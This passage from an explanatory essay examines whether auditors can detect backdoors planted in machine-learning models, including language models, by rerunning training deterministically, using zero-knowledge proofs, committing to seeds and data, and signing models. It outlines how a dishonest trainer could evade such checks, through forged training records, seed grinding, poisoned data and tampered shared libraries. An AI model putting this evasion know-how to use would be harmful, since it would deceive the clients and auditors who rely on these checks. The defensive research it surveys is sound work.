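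Pruning, clipping and added noise did not reliably remove the backdoor in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* either. One well-known form of pruning removes weights that are inactive on clean data, assuming the backdoor is concentrated there, and then fine-tunes the network to recover its accuracy. That assumption fits this attack poorly, because ordinary images also use the direction that the attack strengthens.

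The experimenters could measure how well each treatment worked because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. A customer without the trigger can measure only how much accuracy the model lost. If the backdoor is undetectable, she has no direct way to check whether the treatment worked, so she has to rely on a proof or on results from other people's models.

### How far the guarantees reach towards language models

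The 2022 and 2024 theorems do not cover large language models. The averaging theorem requires numerical inputs to which a defender can add small amounts of noise, and a single output score that she can average. The self-correction theorems require a rule for calculating the answer to one prompt from the answers to random, unrelated prompts, and ordinary questions have no obvious such rule. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their 2024 results as preliminary. They propose further work on finding broader classes of real data that allow self-correction and on using the model's weights as well as its answers.

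A developer could reword each prompt at random several times and take the most common answer. This might well disable a trigger that depends on exact wording. But it resembles averaging over noisy copies more than self-correction, because every version is the same question in different words. If the trigger is the subject of the question, all the versions will contain it.

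## Checking the training run instead of the weights

The bank that hired Snoogle can also check how the company produced the classifier. If honest training always produced exactly the same weights, an auditor could repeat it and compare her weights with Snoogle's, as a compiler auditor compares a binary with the one correct binary. But two honest training runs rarely produce the same weights.

### Why a second run gives different weights

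Diverse double-compiling removes the differences between two compilers by compiling a second time. Training has no such second stage, so if the auditor retrains the classifier with her own random numbers, her weights will differ from Snoogle's even if Snoogle was honest.

Using the trainer's random seed removes most, but not all, of the difference. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts, and different models of GPU add and round the parts differently. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001, whose correct value is 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 returned 0.002, but its L40S returned 0.

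Such errors accumulate over a training run. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that two runs with the same configuration produce meaningfully different models even when they differ only in effects this small. An auditor can either accept an approximate match or find a way to make the match exact.

### Approximate matches

Hengrui Jia and colleagues took the first approach in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and records the data used between them. A verifier repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and accepts the record if her result is close enough to the saved weights. The method was meant to show that a model's owner had done the computation to train it, so it was secure only if forging a record took at least as much computation as training.

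*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) later undermined that by describing forgeries that pass under different verification settings and take a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed. It concludes that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training behaves.

The tolerance also makes backdoors harder to detect. A trainer could try to move the weights in a secret direction by spreading the change over many intervals and keeping each part within the tolerance. Later training might undo some of the change, but the verifier would have no reason to reject any interval.

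In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed verifying the claimed training data instead. Their method relies on models temporarily overfitting, or doing unusually well on examples they have just seen. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) says that the method resists several known ways of forging training records, but that it covers only supervised learning and the overfitting may not always occur. The method is also poorly suited to finding a few extra examples among millions. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to approximate checks in general, since a few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

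### Copying the trainer's rounding decisions

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh found a way for two parties with different GPUs to get identical weights. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. Another GPU's 64-bit results differ only slightly, so they usually round to the same 32-bit number.

The exception is a value close to a rounding boundary. If the trainer gets 2.5001 and the auditor gets 2.4999, rounding to whole numbers gives 3 and 2. The trainer therefore logs whether he rounded such values up or down. When the auditor's value falls on the other side of the boundary, she copies his choice.

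The parties can then settle a dispute without comparing every step:

1. The trainer stores a hash of the weights at each checkpoint. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the weights changes. He combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each entry is a hash of the entries below it, so a single hash at the top covers the whole run.
2. The auditor repeats the training and builds her own tree. If the top hashes match, so do all the checkpoints.
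3. If they differ, the parties compare entries further down until they find the first checkpoint at which they disagree.
4. A judge needs to rerun only the training just before that checkpoint to see who is wrong.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this with three types of NVIDIA GPU. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Every pair of GPUs produced identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

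Storage was the main overhead. The compressed log for ResNet-50 took 96 MB per training step, or about 7.5 terabytes for what would be a full run of 78,200 steps. Almost all of the log was unnecessary because the auditor had to correct only about 25 values per step, but the trainer could not tell in advance which values would need correcting.

The log also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom. If he knows which GPU the auditor will use, he can work out which values she will correct and choose how they are rounded. Srivastava and colleagues argue that he could not plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, because he still has to use the agreed data and settings. That seems likely, since each choice changes one number by a tiny amount. But 25 choices per step add up to nearly two million over the ResNet-50 run, and the researchers leave open what a trainer could do with that many.

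### Arithmetic that is the same on every machine

The log is unnecessary if both parties' machines do exactly the same arithmetic. Badash and colleagues achieved this for matrix multiplication without changing anything on the trainer's side. They fed chosen numbers to three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, worked out the order of addition and the rounding rules from the results, and wrote a program that follows the same order and rules on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the GPUs' bit for bit on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. The auditor has to know which GPU the trainer used, and the experiments did not cover a complete training run.

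Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn instead changed the trainer's software. Their library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every machine and standardizes other behavior that differs between chips, such as whether to treat extremely small numbers as zero. It also replaces the usual random number generators, which can give different sequences on different chips even with the same seed. RepOps computes each random number from the seed and a position in the sequence, so every machine gets the same result.

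They used the library to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. They published the data, the training code, a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and a full checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on a single machine, including a laptop with an Apple chip. Training took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs, and the method ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than standard software.

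A fixed order is not always enough on chips from different manufacturers, because they may round the intermediate results of low-precision calculations differently. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, avoided the problem by making sums exact. They used a 4-bit format in which blocks of 32 numbers share a scale, and each number is a whole multiple, from −12 to 12, of half that scale. In a common unit, every product aₖbₖ in a sum is therefore a whole number. A 32-bit floating-point number can store whole numbers up to 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, without rounding. If

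$$\sum_k |a_k b_k| < 2^{24},$$

then no partial sum needs rounding (provided that the values stay within the format's range), and the order of addition makes no difference.

For example, suppose a sum has 4,096 products and all the blocks have the same scale. Each product is at most 12 × 12 = 144, so the total is at most 589,824, well below the 24-bit limit. If the scales vary by a factor of eight on both sides, the worst case is 64 times larger, about 38 million, and the sum might need rounding. CertiSum checks for this during training and uses a slower exact method where necessary. In a test on web text, at least 99.2% of matrix multiplication outputs met the limit.

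Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips, and the training state matched bit for bit. With the manufacturers' own software, the losses differed from the first step onward, by as much as 13% on the same text. Exact sums increased the time per step by 12% to 61% for large inputs and by up to 77% for smaller ones. This overhead is much smaller than that of OPEN-1B's method, but 200 steps is short compared with a full training run.

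Developers also have their own reasons to make training repeatable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made its training software deterministic, with little loss of speed, because this helps its engineers find faults. This makes it more plausible that a leading laboratory could support an audit that reruns the training, though an outside auditor would also need the data, the code and a lot of hardware.

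### How much of a run to repeat

At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured, one H100 GPU, the kind they used, would take about 15 minutes to check a typical training step of OPEN-1B and 2.4 years to check the whole run. They therefore propose that many auditors each check a few steps.

Spot checks would catch a trainer who skipped much of the work. If he falsified 50 of the run's 810 checkpoint intervals, an auditor who repeated a random tenth of them would catch him about 99.5% of the time. But someone who plants a backdoor by editing the weights needs to falsify only one interval, and the same auditor would catch him only 10% of the time. To rule out such an edit, at least one honest auditor has to check each interval, though different auditors can check different intervals. They must also confirm that each interval starts with exactly the weights the previous one ended with.

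### Proving the run without repeating it

Snoogle could use a zero-knowledge proof to show the bank that it trained the model correctly, without the bank repeating the training or seeing the data. Checking the proof takes little work, but Snoogle has to turn every operation of every training step into equations and prove that they hold.

Proving a training run currently takes too long to be practical for large models. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, proves single training steps of a simplified VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights. Srivastava and colleagues report that it takes 22 minutes to prove a step on 16 images, while *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 15 minutes. One pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes 3,125 such steps, so proving it would take between 33 and 48 days. Srivastava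 and colleagues' own method took six seconds per step to train and audit a network of this type.

Proving less reduces the computation required. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only the small correction that LoRA adds to an existing model, and reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take two to four days. Such a proof would not rule out a backdoor in the existing model.

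Liang and colleagues check a model's test performance instead of its training. The trainer first commits to the weights by publishing a value that fixes them without revealing them. The auditor chooses test questions only after this commitment, so the trainer cannot adapt the model to them. The trainer then proves how well the committed model does on the questions. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The auditor learns only how the model behaves on the inputs she chose, so a model with the signature backdoor would pass.

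Proofs could also help when the data are private. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the trainer commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then request the result of a calculation on the hidden data, such as the number of examples that contain a suspicious phrase.

| Method | Largest model tested | What the test covered | Cost |
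|---|---|---|---|
| Copied rounding decisions (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million weights | Fine-tuning | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time, plus large logs |
| Fixed order of operations (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion | Training from scratch | 5.2 to 6.8 times the training time |
| Exact sums (Rhyner and colleagues) | About 8 billion | 200 steps | 12% to 77% more time per step |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training (Kaizen) | 10 million | Single steps | 15 to 22 minutes per step |
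| Zero-knowledge proof of test results (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | No training | 131 seconds for the main operations |

### Who chooses the random numbers

If the trainer altered only the random numbers, as in the random cosine layer, an auditor who reruns the training exactly, using the random numbers from the trainer's records, will get the same backdoored weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that he drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them together, which is safe if at least one server is honest.

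A model may need billions of random numbers, but a generator can compute them all from a 256-bit seed. In the Python version of the cosine backdoor, the probability that a given secret would fit all 1,200 units of an honest layer was about 10⁻⁸³⁹. There are only about 10⁷⁷ possible seeds, so almost certainly none of them would make a standard generator produce a layer that fits the secret. To plant this backdoor, the trainer has to supply the random numbers himself or use a generator he designed.

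Choosing the seed would still give the attacker some power. By trying a million seeds, he could expect to find one with a property that occurs once in a million random draws. If training is deterministic, he could also do the exact run in advance and adjust a few poisoned examples until the backdoor worked. If he has to commit to the data before he knows the seed, the examples must work for most seeds, which should be harder.

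### Committing to the code and data first

The following protocol combines shared random numbers with the hashes and reruns described above:

1. The trainer fixes the training code, the data, the architecture, all the settings and the exact rules of arithmetic. He publishes a hash C of all of these. He also picks a long random number r₁ and publishes its hash, but keeps the number secret.
2. The auditor then picks her own random number r₂ and publishes it.
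3. The trainer reveals r₁, and the auditor checks it against the hash. The seed is a hash of C, r₁ and r₂ together.
4. A standard generator computes every random number in the run from the seed, including the initial weights and the order of the data.
5. The trainer runs the committed code. He publishes a hash of the training state after every step and gives the auditors regular checkpoints.
6. The auditors compute the initial weights from the seed, repeat every interval and check that the final hash matches the delivered model.

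The trainer cannot fit his code or data to the seed, because he commits to them before he sees r₂. The auditor cannot control the seed either, because she does not know r₁ when she picks r₂. The trainer learns the seed before the auditor does, so he could refuse to reveal r₁ if he disliked the result. A refusal must therefore count as a failed audit, or he could keep restarting until he got a seed he wanted.

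Restarts during training raise the same problem. Long runs sometimes go wrong, and engineers then change a setting or skip some data. Donaghy and colleagues skipped ten updates in which the gradient was unusually large. The committed code must include rules for such cases, because deciding by hand would let the trainer make a new choice after seeing the seed.

### What a matching rerun rules out

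Even a complete rerun establishes only that the committed code, data and seed produce the delivered weights. The table applies this to the kinds of attack described earlier:

| Attack | Result of a complete rerun | What else the auditor must check |
|---|---|---|
| Altered random weights in the first layer | Mismatch | Nothing |
| Weights edited during or after training | Mismatch | Nothing |
| Training data that the trainer did not disclose | Mismatch | Nothing |
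| Altered loss or hidden branch in the committed code | Match | The code |
| Poisoned examples in the committed data | Match | The data |
| Backdoor in the model from which training started | Match | How that model was trained |
| Tampered library that both parties use | Match | The library, or a rerun without it |
| Tampering by a compiler after training | Not covered | The compiled model |

Rerunning the training would expose the backdoors that are hardest to find in the weights, including the statistically undetectable one. If the trainer altered the first layer, the auditor could see without solving a lattice problem that it differs from the layer the seed produces.

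The auditor can read the training code, but nobody can read 400 billion tokens of text, and a poisoned example may look ordinary. She can still estimate how much poisoned data it would take for the model to learn a backdoor. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) trained models on data with increasing shares of poisoned examples. They used a backdoor that is very easy to learn, with a trigger covering 5% to 10% of each input, and recorded the smallest share at which the model began to learn it. Realistic backdoors have smaller triggers and should need more examples, so this share is a rough lower limit. The researchers raised the limit three- to fivefold, with a slight loss of accuracy, by choosing different training settings.

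Their method assumes that the attacker controls only part of the data and that the training software is sound. A rerun checks the training but not the data, so the two complement each other. But the limit is useful only if the auditor has some reason to believe that an attacker supplied less than that share of the data, and she has no such reason if Snoogle chose all of it.

Verified training works when the client knows what training it wants and pays only for the computing. A bank that hires Snoogle for its expertise also relies on it to choose the data and write the code, and rerunning the training cannot show that those choices were honest. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this the more serious weakness of the approach.

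A tool shared by both parties can defeat the comparison, as the altered `strip` did for compilers. OPEN-1B was trained with RepOps, Gensyn's proprietary library, and its audit software uses the same library. If RepOps contained a deterministic alteration, every replay would reproduce it. An auditor could avoid this by writing her own library from the published rules of arithmetic and comparing the results bit for bit. This comes close to diverse double-compiling, because two independent programs must give the same output. Exact sums make this easier, because their correct results do not depend on how the software computes them.

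### Signed models and provenance records

Most organisations that download a model will never repeat its training, but they can check where it came from. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool for signing models. The tool hashes each file in a model and signs the list of hashes. Anyone can then confirm who signed the model and that nobody has changed it since.

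A provenance record describes how a file was made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard for ordinary software, specifies records that name the build system, the process and the main inputs. At its first level, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service has to generate and sign it. At the third, the service must also prevent the people running the build from forging it.

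These measures would stop an attacker who replaced a model on a download site, but not Snoogle, which could sign a backdoored model with its own valid key and provide an accurate record of the code and data it used. The record also would not reveal that a library was compromised before the build service installed it. A signature is still useful after a rerun, because it lets a customer confirm that she received the model the auditors checked.

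Current law regulates the training process mainly by requiring documentation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires most providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained them and where the data came from, and to publish a summary of the training content. It also allows the European Commission to request access to a model, including its source code. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Neither law requires developers to make training repeatable or to take their random seed from an outside source.
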